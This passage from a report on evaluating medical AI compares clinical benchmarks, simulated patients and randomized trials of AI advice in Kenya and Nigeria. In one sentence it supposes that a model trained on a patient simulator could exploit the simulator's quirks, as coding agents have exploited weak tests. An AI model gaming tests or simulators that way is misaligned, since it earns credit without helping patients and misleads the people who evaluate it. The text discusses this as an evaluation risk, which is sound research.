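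None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison with current models, so there is no good evidence that the gap has narrowed or widened. Better medical knowledge alone could do little to help people identify their condition, because the 2024 models already named a relevant one 95% of the time when they had the full description. Newer models would have to get better at asking about symptoms that users leave out and at making clear which explanation is most likely. The models' advice on dispositions has more room to improve, so higher vignette scores could more plausibly lead to better decisions there.

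## Can a better clinical benchmark capture what patients do?

In the Oxford trial, people did much worse than models that had read a complete vignette. Some of that gap might disappear if benchmarks were more like real consultations. Researchers have tried to make them more realistic by using hospital records, graded conversations, copies of record systems, and language models that play patients.

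### Why clinical care is hard to reproduce

Clinical care lacks the four properties that make software work sandboxable: exact copies, recorded inputs, quick checks and repeatable attempts.

A hospital can test a model on a copy of a patient's record, but the model can't go back and examine the patient. If nobody pressed on the student's abdomen on the night she fell ill, no later test can show whether that would have hurt.

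What a patient reports also depends on the questions she is asked and what she remembers, whereas a bug report contains the same words whichever model receives it. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people's own accounts of their medical history identified only 17.4% of the strokes visible on brain scans. Some people also hold things back on purpose. Bean and colleagues report that one participant in the Oxford trial apparently withheld a detail to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

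Clinical results often take a long time to arrive, while the final tests for a coding task usually take seconds. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) count an antidepressant as successful if the patient took it for at least ten weeks without switching to or adding another.

Nobody can rerun a patient's treatment from the same starting point. A surgeon who has removed an appendix can't go back and try antibiotics instead.

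### The missing counterfactual

A counterfactual is what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For a patient who could have surgery or antibiotics, the effect of choosing surgery is:

effect = result with surgery − result with antibiotics

A patient's record shows what happened after the treatment she received, but not what would have happened after a different one. With code, researchers can apply two patches to identical copies of a program and see both results.

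When a model recommends something the doctors didn't do, patient records don't show how well it would have worked. Suppose a hospital has the records of 100 patients with appendicitis, and a model recommends antibiotics alone for 50 of them. The doctors tried this in only 20 of those 50, and 18 of the 20, or 90%, recovered without surgery. The rate for all 50 would probably be lower, because the doctors probably chose antibiotics for the mildest cases. If only 60% of the other 30 patients would have recovered on antibiotics, the rate would be 36 out of 50, or 72%. The records are consistent with either rate, because none of those 30 patients took antibiotics alone. Analysts can adjust for recorded differences, such as age or temperature, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that someone looked very ill.

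More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Shawon and colleagues used the records of 58,446 people with depression, which covered 466,752 instances of antidepressant use, or about eight per person. Many patients had therefore tried more than one drug, but always one after another. Someone who starts a second drug after the first has failed is no longer in the same condition, so the second result doesn't show how well that drug would have worked if taken first.

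Advice has the same problem. A chat log may show that a student went to bed after reading a long, cautious reply, but not whether she would have gone to the hospital after a shorter, firmer one. A randomized trial can answer this question for groups, but not for any one person. Randomly assigning the replies makes the groups alike on average, so the difference between their results estimates the average effect.

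This problem mostly doesn't affect diagnosis. The student either has appendicitis or doesn't, whichever model reads her case, so a benchmark can score diagnoses much more easily than treatments or advice.

### From hospital records to step-by-step cases

Only 5% of evaluations of medical AI used real patient data, according to a review in the medical journal *JAMA* cited by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. Stanford Medicine (2026) similarly complains that many claims of "superhuman" performance rely on narrow benchmarks or controlled tests that leave out the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care.

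Hospital records contain real patients' data, including the gaps and irrelevant results that the writer of a vignette would remove. In 2024, Hager and colleagues tested Llama 2-generation models on the records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal conditions, including appendicitis. The models were less accurate than doctors, and their diagnoses changed with the order in which they received the information.

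Newer models do far better on this kind of test. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a study published in *Science* in April 2026, in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients and deciding how to manage their care. Some cases came from an emergency department, including one in which the model correctly suggested that a patient's symptoms came from lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

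Harvard Medical School's *LLM outperformed physicians on clinical tasks spanning published cases* describes the task as reviewing a messy patient chart and deciding what to do next. By then, a nurse or doctor has already chosen which questions to ask and which tests to order, and the chart contains the answers and results. No clinician has done this work for the student typing at midnight, who has no chart.

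Graded conversations start from the user's own message. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, with grading criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion adds points for something a reply should do or subtracts them for something it should not, and a language model decides which criteria the reply meets:

score = points earned / highest possible points

Suppose the criteria for the student's message give 10 points for advising her to seek urgent care and 5 for asking whether the pain has moved. They subtract 8 for suggesting a laxative, which can be dangerous in appendicitis. A reply that advises urgent care but doesn't ask about the pain scores 10 / 15, or 67%. If it also suggests a laxative, the score drops to 2 / 15, or 13%.

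Such a benchmark can reward a model for asking a good question and penalize it for burying the question at the end of a long answer. But the conversation stops at the model's reply, so nobody answers the question. The points also reflect what physicians think of the reply, which is a proxy for what the student would do after reading it.

MedAgentBench is closer to a coding sandbox. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025) describes its virtual hospital record system, which has 100 realistic patient profiles and 300 tasks written by physicians. An AI agent has to find information in the records, order tests and prescribe drugs. In the first round of testing, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 70% of the tasks, and newer models have since done considerably better. Researchers can copy the system and repeat every task because the patients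 exist only as records. For the same reason, the benchmark can't measure whether a patient would turn up for a blood test that the agent correctly ordered.

Step-by-step cases make the model gather the information itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test, SDBench, built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model or physician being tested first reads a few sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

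Nori and colleagues work at Microsoft, whose system MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, for example, while another looks for evidence against the leading one. Microsoft published new results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these scores:

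| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex published cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

MAI-DxO outscored the physicians by 47 points on the complex cases and by 33 on the more typical ones. Access to textbooks and online references alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points. The measured benefit of a medical AI system can therefore depend heavily on the choice of cases and on the resources the physicians may use. Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists.

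SDBench also has the problem of the missing counterfactual. In early trials, physicians and models often asked for details or test results that were not in the published case. The gatekeeper replied that these were not available, which revealed that the request departed from what the original doctors had done. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent results that fit the rest of the case. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, which included both real and invented findings, and flagged only eight as potentially problematic. The physicians could judge whether an invented result was plausible, but nobody could check what the test would have shown.

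Unlike a real patient, the gatekeeper also has the whole file, answers in clinical language, and never forgets or hides anything. SDBench can therefore measure whether a model asks the right questions, but not whether a frightened or forgetful person could answer them.

### How well do language models play patients?

A simulated user, a language model instructed to play a patient or customer, could in principle supply the missing behavior. Bean and colleagues tested this by repeating their trial with simulated users. They gave a language model each vignette and the two questions that human participants had answered, and told it to consult one of the three chatbots before answering. They ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of chatbot and vignette.

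| | Chatbot alone, full vignette | Simulated users with chatbot | People with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

On conditions, the simulated users lost 34 points and people lost at least 60, so the simulation reproduced more than half of the average drop. It reproduced none of the drop on dispositions, and a company that relied on it would have concluded that conversation does no harm to people's decisions about where to seek care.

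The simulated users were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, either all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. Real participants with the same combination varied much more. Two of them explained their choices in a way that treated the chatbot somewhat like a person, and one of the two gave the reason that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A simulation that gets the average wrong could still be useful if it identified the cases that people find difficult. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating people's accuracy on each case to that of the simulated users. A slope of 1 would mean that a case 10 points easier for simulated users was also 10 points easier for people, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. For conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for the three chatbots, so the simulation did not identify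 which cases people found difficult.

For dispositions, the slopes were 0.33 (±0.25) for GPT-4o, 0.31 (±0.31) for Llama 3 and 0.20 (±0.38) for Command R+. Bean and colleagues call this weakly predictive. Because almost all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means people were about 33 percentage points more accurate on the cases simulated users always got right than on those they always got wrong. This difference would be useful if it were reliable, but with ten cases per chatbot, only the GPT-4o result is clearly above zero.

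A study of customer service shows in more detail how simulated users differ from people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent changes flight bookings or handles orders and returns while a language model plays the customer. They compared how 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

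The simulators were too cooperative. They often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might ask only for help with a return. Short messages made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 29% of people's, and polite ones made up 49%, compared with 15%. Simulators were also less likely than people to blame the agent when something went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

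Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of realism into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover users' behavior, such as how much information they give at a time and how they react to errors. The other two cover how often the agent succeeds with users and how they rate it afterward. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

However, the index gives a customer's writing style as much weight as the agent's success rate, and some simulators were much closer to people on success rates alone. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rates at each level. Its rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rates with people by an average of 9.6 points. Its rates with different groups of people differed by 8.1 points on the same measure. So a simulator can imitate a customer poorly and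 still give a fairly good estimate of how often an agent will succeed.

The benchmark's grader, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, was another source of error. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful, and that a third of those it marked as passes were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can also be wrong, for example if they don't notice an incorrect booking. But a benchmark with perfectly realistic customers would still need a definition of success.

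Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. The gap could well be larger there, since a customer can look up an order number, while a patient may not know which symptom matters. Their human participants also dealt with only one agent model, so the study can't show whether simulators and people would rank several agents in the same order.

### Making simulated patients more realistic

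Studies of simulated patients have found similar faults. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with real people in conversations about depression. The people averaged 18 words per message, and the simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319. Throughout the first 16 messages, more than 40% of the people were still stuck on their problems. Most of the simulated patients began to move on after about three messages and soon sounded more positive. If a benchmark used them to test an AI therapist, the therapist could get credit for an improvement that was built into the simulator.

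More capable models don't automatically make simulated patients more realistic. The most realistic simulator in *PSI-Bench* used a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the method used to make a model act as a patient affected realism more than the choice of model did. Twenty mental health professionals largely agreed with the benchmark's realism ranking. When they compared simulators at least four places apart, their majority choice matched the ranking 92% of the time. The human conversations used for comparison are a weakness, because they came from actors and crowd workers. Privacy rules make real therapy sessions very hard to obtain.

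Some of the faults in simulated patients can be fixed. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with human actors in the role of patients with respiratory illnesses. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply, GPT-4o 11.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.2, although the wordiest model averaged 89.7. But all ten models used fewer hesitations and filler words than the actors, and their replies followed the clinician's questions more closely. No model was the most human-like on every measure.

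Mansouri and colleagues took a more direct approach with *VeriSim*, which adds six kinds of communication problems to a simulated patient: poor memory, limited knowledge of medical terms, strong emotion, rambling, reluctance to admit something embarrassing, and fixed ideas from reading online. Researchers can set the severity of each. A patient with a poor memory might say the chest pain began "maybe last week" instead of "three days ago, Tuesday morning".

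A model told to be confused may invent symptoms. *VeriSim* checks for this by breaking each reply into medical claims, comparing them with the patient's record and a medical database, and sending the reply back if a claim is false. This reduced the share of replies with invented symptoms from 24.2% to 6.7%, and the realism rating fell only from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5.

Mansouri and colleagues then had seven models diagnose 300 simulated patients, once with clear communication and once with two of the six problems present. Accuracy fell by 15 to 25 points, and conversations grew 34% to 55% longer. Irrelevant remarks that misled the model were the most common cause of error. For instance, if a patient with pneumonia rambled about a family trip, the model might start looking for an infection caught while traveling.

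| Model | Clear communication | With two problems | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 |

The seven models rank the same in both columns, and the gap between the best and the worst grows from 26.5 to 35.7 points. If these patients are realistic, a benchmark with ideal patients overstates accuracy but still identifies the best model. In the Oxford trial, however, the differences between models mostly disappeared once people used them. This is probably because the trial scored what people decided, while *VeriSim* scores the model's diagnosis. Making simulated patients ramble or forget more would not add that decision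 to the benchmark.

The size of the drop also depends partly on the researchers' settings. One communication problem lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, and two lowered it further. Mansouri and colleagues chose two because one understated the difficulty of a realistic encounter, while three made the replies less realistic. One physician and one nurse rated the conversations as realistic, but nobody checked whether the patients in them forget, ramble or hold something back as often as real patients do. The drop of 15 to 25 points therefore measures how sensitive models are to these problems, but doesn't estimate how much accuracy they would lose in a clinic.

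It is useful to measure how sensitive a tool is to the way patients describe their health. Shawon and colleagues ran 500 simulated conversations with an AI tool that helps choose an antidepressant. A patient who knows a lot about health might mention "20 mg of fluoxetine", while another might talk about a morning pill for her nerves. The tool's first choice of medical term was right 81.9% of the time for the simulated patients with the most health knowledge, but only 47.6% for those with the least. Its recommendations also became less accurate as health knowledge fell. Its developers can work on that weakness before any real patient uses the tool, even if the exact percentages differ in practice.

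### Could simulation become good enough?

There is a good case that a better benchmark could capture what patients do. A simulator only has to predict how a group of patients will do with one model compared with another, without imitating any particular patient. The customer-service simulators' success rates were already almost as close to people's as those of different groups of people were to one another. In the Oxford trial, a language model simply told to act as a patient reproduced more than half of the drop in identifying conditions.

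Most simulators so far have also been general chatbots, which are trained to be clear, helpful and well informed. That is nearly the opposite of what imitating a patient requires. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users, and these did no better than the general chatbots. But Zhou's team attributes the low success rates with these models to their limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions, so a leading model trained on many real consultations might do much better. Chatbot companies already have huge numbers of real health conversations, and in some of them the user presumably returns later and mentions what happened. Among the GPT models in the study, the more capable ones also imitated customers more realistically, though other model families showed no reliable trend.

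If such a simulator existed, medical models could practice on it thousands of times, much as coding agents practice on software repairs. They could learn to ask about a fever the patient hasn't mentioned and to put urgent advice first.

However, a simulator can learn how patients make decisions only from data on real patients' decisions. Better simulators would still need this data and would make it more valuable. Researchers could follow a few thousand patients, train or adjust a simulator on what they did, and use it to test many models that those patients never used.

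Even this would work only as long as people reacted to new models as they had to the old ones. If some people follow advice because a chatbot seems confident, a model that seems more confident could change how many of them go to the hospital, and a simulator based on older conversations might miss the change. A model trained on the simulator could also learn to exploit its quirks, as coding agents have learned to exploit weak tests. If the simulated patients answered every question fully, training would do little to teach the model how to help people who don't.

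Simulated users are also hard to make realistic. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one simulator, GPT-5-mini, to make it behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more realistic, but on the 50 tasks they tried, its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people grew from 18 to 29 points. They consider this a small first experiment, not proof that better instructions can't work.

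They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. This seems sensible for medicine too, because it would cost much less than testing every model with people and would show when a simulator was no longer reliable.

### Which part of the gap can better tests close?

In the Oxford trial, about 26 points of the gap in identifying conditions arose during the conversations. Better tests could in principle capture most of this loss, because researchers can study it in transcripts and reproduce it with simulated patients who leave out the same details.

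The other 35 points depended on which answers participants chose. A rubric can penalize confusing replies, but only people can show which reply they find clearest, and they don't have to be ill to do so. Only studies of real patients can show whether they act on the advice and get better.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the model ask about details the user left out? | Rubrics and simulated patients |
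| Which details do patients usually leave out? | Records of real conversations |
| Which of the model's suggestions do people adopt? | Trials with people, who may be acting |
| Do patients go to the hospital when the model tells them to? | Follow-up of real patients |
| Would different advice or treatment have led to better health? | Randomized trials with real patients |

Clinical benchmarks could improve a lot on the first three rows. A benchmark with forgetful patients, realistic wording and penalties for confusing replies would be much closer to real use than an exam, and a model that failed it would probably fail real patients too. Passing it would be weaker evidence that a model would help real patients, because the benchmark would still leave out the patient's decision and the result.

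Microsoft plans a study that would fill only part of this gap. Patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently, according to EconoTimes. Real patients, who leave things out and misunderstand things, would replace the gatekeeper. But agreement with physicians is a proxy outcome, and would not by itself show whether patients made better decisions or became healthier.

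## What happened when clinicians used AI advice with real patients?

A clinician can examine a patient, order tests and ask about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned. AI advice might therefore do more good in a clinic than it did in the Oxford trial, where members of the public had to decide what to tell the chatbot.

Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has taken part in two large tests of AI advice. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a physician. While an officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes, but the officer makes every decision. A green light means the tool found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice on a moderate concern. A red alert warns of a serious problem, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

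NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

### Fewer errors in the notes

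In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had it. For the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The study's other figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and that about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57% without it.

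The evidence on patients' health was much weaker. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### A trial that followed the patients

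*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a second test at the same network. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost track of only 90.

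The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported problems without knowing which patients' officers had used AI.

The notes were again better with AI. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the physicians rated a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high in the AI group. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

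### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. Without any adjustment, the trial's odds ratio is:

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

The raw odds of treatment failure were 8% higher with AI, while the adjusted odds were 23% lower. NPR reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures.

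This can happen when the AI group treats more of its patients at clinics where failures are common. In the invented example below, AI lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but the AI group has a higher failure rate overall because three-quarters of its patients are at the clinic with sicker patients.

| Invented clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A (sicker patients) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
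| B (healthier patients) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 39 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 79 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The real trial had a similar imbalance. At one clinic, Kawangware, officers with AI saw 329 of the patients in the analysis and those without it saw 24. At another, Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Random assignment didn't prevent this because the researchers assigned 103 officers rather than thousands of individual patients, so a clinic could easily end up with mostly officers who had AI or mostly officers who didn't. The adjustment also accounts for differences between officers, since one officer with many patients and an unusual failure rate can noticeably change a group's total.

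The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't establish a benefit, because its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The estimates favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Each clinic had few failures, and the statistical method pulls the clinics' estimates toward their average, so they tend to agree.

### Why a useful benefit is still possible

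The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. A tool that cut failures from 2% to 1.5% would still be valuable, but the standard formula for trial size suggests that detecting this would take four to five times as many patients, or roughly 40,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

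Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. If that estimate held across Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, AI Consult would prevent about 2,000 treatment failures annually. The model costs about four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. Those savings would cover the cost of running the model, but not of installing and maintaining the whole system.

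Some features of the trial may have hidden a benefit, if there was one. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which leaves less room for improvement than at most clinics. Officers in the two groups also worked side by side and could share what they learned. And 14 days is too short to show the results of treating a condition such as high blood pressure.

### Three kinds of graders in Nigeria

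In both Penda studies, physicians who had never met the patients judged the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of review with the opinions of physicians who had examined the same patients, and with laboratory tests.

At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. An on-site physician examined and treated the same patient, then rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. For ethical reasons, the health workers' plans did not affect treatment, so the study couldn't measure changes in patients' health.

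After seeing the AI advice, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and laboratory tests for 33%. The apparent value of these changes depended on the grader.

| Grader | Patients | Result with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers themselves | 642 | Said it helped them provide better care in 95% of cases |
| Academic physicians reading records | 59 | Share of plans with an error fell by 16 points, from 63% |
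| On-site physicians, same patients | 59 | Fell by 4 points, from 93% (not significant) |
| On-site physicians, larger sample | 450 | Fell by 1 point, from 64% (not significant) |

The academic physicians' result doesn't estimate the benefit for patients in general. Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 cases because the on-site physician had considered the original plan especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate improvement in the on-site physicians' ratings. But the two groups disagreed more clearly about which plan would do less harm. The academics preferred the revised plan 25 percentage points more often than the original. The on-site physicians preferred the original 7 points more often, which could be chance.

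In the larger sample, the on-site physicians found a few small changes. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share that left out care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

The laboratory results were mixed too. The researchers offered tests for malaria, anemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The AI advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add 27 anemia tests and 15 urine tests, with one positive result in each group. Only 4% of the added anemia tests were positive, compared with about 11% when the researchers tested adults with symptoms more broadly, so the model wasn't good at picking out the patients who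 needed the test.

### Why the grader changes the answer

A reviewer who reads only the notes can't see what they omit. Suppose a health worker sees a patient with a cough, doesn't listen to her lungs and writes down a cold. The treatment suits a cold, so the reviewer finds nothing wrong, but a physician who listens to her chest may hear signs of pneumonia. The AI model has the same limitation because it uses the same notes. It can sometimes prompt a further examination, as it did for Njeri, but only when something in the notes, such as a high heart rate, suggests a problem.

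AI advice can also improve clinicians' notes more than their care. By the end of Korom and colleagues' study, the median note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other group. The largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in taking the patient's history and examining the patient. Some officers probably asked more questions, which is better care, but others may only have written down more of the answers, and a reviewer can't easily tell which happened.

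The problem may be worse when the grader is another language model. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the notes, and its ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that this could be because clinicians had already revised the notes during the visit to pass a similar model's checks. But physicians' ratings are imprecise too, since two physicians reviewing the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict.

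But missing information doesn't fully explain the results in Nigeria. The academic physicians could read the on-site physician's notes and the test results, so they knew much more than the health workers had written down. When Abaluck and colleagues also gave the model the on-site physicians' descriptions of the patients' symptoms and examinations, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan further from the physician's.

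The graders also seem to have disagreed about how much the same treatment would help. A manual review suggested that much of the disagreement involved patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI advice led health workers to change these patients' care, and the academics expected larger health gains from the changes than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that someone who came in about another problem would keep up the treatment. Only following the patients for years could show which group was right.

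Patients' reactions can also be misleading. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Some patients probably wanted a drug they didn't need and looked for it elsewhere when the clinician refused. A benchmark that treated fewer return visits as success could therefore reward bad prescribing.

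More important outcomes can be harder to study. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that it is easier to tell whether a model caused a change in something close to its advice, such as the quality of a note, than in the death rate, which depends on many other things. The Penda trial had this problem, with a clear result for notes and an uncertain one for patients.

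### From good advice to better health

AI advice improves a patient's health only if it is correct, the clinician accepts it, the treatment changes, and the new treatment works better than the old one would have. A benchmark usually measures only whether the advice is correct.

How good the AI's advice appears depends on the standard used to judge it. In the Penda trial, the physicians reviewed 1,000 AI responses with red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. In Nigeria, the standard was agreement with an on-site physician who had seen the patient. Only 53% of the model's recommendations would have moved the health worker's plan closer to that physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away.

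Clinicians often don't accept good advice. In the Penda trial, they fully followed only 20% of the red alerts that physicians reviewed, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The physicians thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified. In the earlier study, one infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts did not display reliably in the first weeks.

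Training helps clinicians use AI advice. During the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts, and treatment errors were only about 4% lower. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert dropped to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Without this kind of effort, staff may use AI tools less over time. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot in a hospital emergency department where use of the tool fell steadily over four weeks.

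But clinicians who follow more advice will also follow more bad advice unless they can recognize it. Health workers in Nigeria followed 37% of the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's and 34% of those that moved them further away. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with an earlier version of AI Consult. Physicians examined 1,469 records from 2024. The advice almost always fit local guidelines, yet clinicians changed nothing in response in 62% of visits. In 115 visits the advice included something potentially harmful, and in 67 of those the clinician adopted at least part of it. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

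Changes in treatment also have to be the right ones. In Nigeria, the many revised prescriptions didn't significantly improve how well treatment matched test results for malaria, anemia or urinary tract infection. In the Penda trial, treatment plans in the notes were better overall, but there was no clear difference in the specific decisions the researchers checked, such as prescribing antibiotics for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved a few hundred patients or fewer, so they could have missed modest improvements.

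Finally, many patients recover whatever the clinician does, and some get worse despite good treatment. Suppose that treatment would fail for 20 of every 1,000 patients without AI. The model gives correct advice for 90% of these 20, clinicians act on it half the time, and the new treatment prevents the failure in half of those cases:

20 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.5 failures prevented

In this example, a model with 90% accuracy prevents less than a quarter of the failures. A perfect model would prevent only 0.5 more failures per 1,000 patients. If clinicians instead acted on correct advice 80% of the time, the original model would prevent 2.7 more per 1,000. Large gains on a benchmark can therefore produce small gains in health, even when the benchmark accurately measures the quality of advice.

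### Trials with clearer benefits

Some AI advice has reduced deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomized trial with 15,965 hospital patients. An AI system analyzed each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the physician if the patient was at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. Most of the reduction was among patients the system had classified as high risk. Their risk of death at any given time was about 31% lower with the warnings (95% interval 10% to 47%).

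That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, close to the five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 that Agweyu and colleagues estimated. The electrocardiogram trial could detect a difference of this size partly because it was larger, its outcome was about twice as common and it randomly assigned individual patients. It shows that AI advice can improve patients' health by influencing physicians who are free to ignore it. But the system gave one specific warning about seriously ill patients, so the trial doesn't show that a language model commenting on every kind of visit would save lives. The same review found only one trial of a language model as a diagnostic aid. That trial used written cases instead of patients, and physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it.

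Emergency departments have had some success as well. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies, eight of them in live or prospective settings. In one, AI helped staff detect a severe type of heart attack and open the blocked artery sooner. In another, it led to eight times as many diagnoses of hepatitis C. Some systems performed worse in several hospitals than they had in tests on past data, but deaths among high-risk patients still fell. Most studies covered only one hospital, so the benefits may differ elsewhere.

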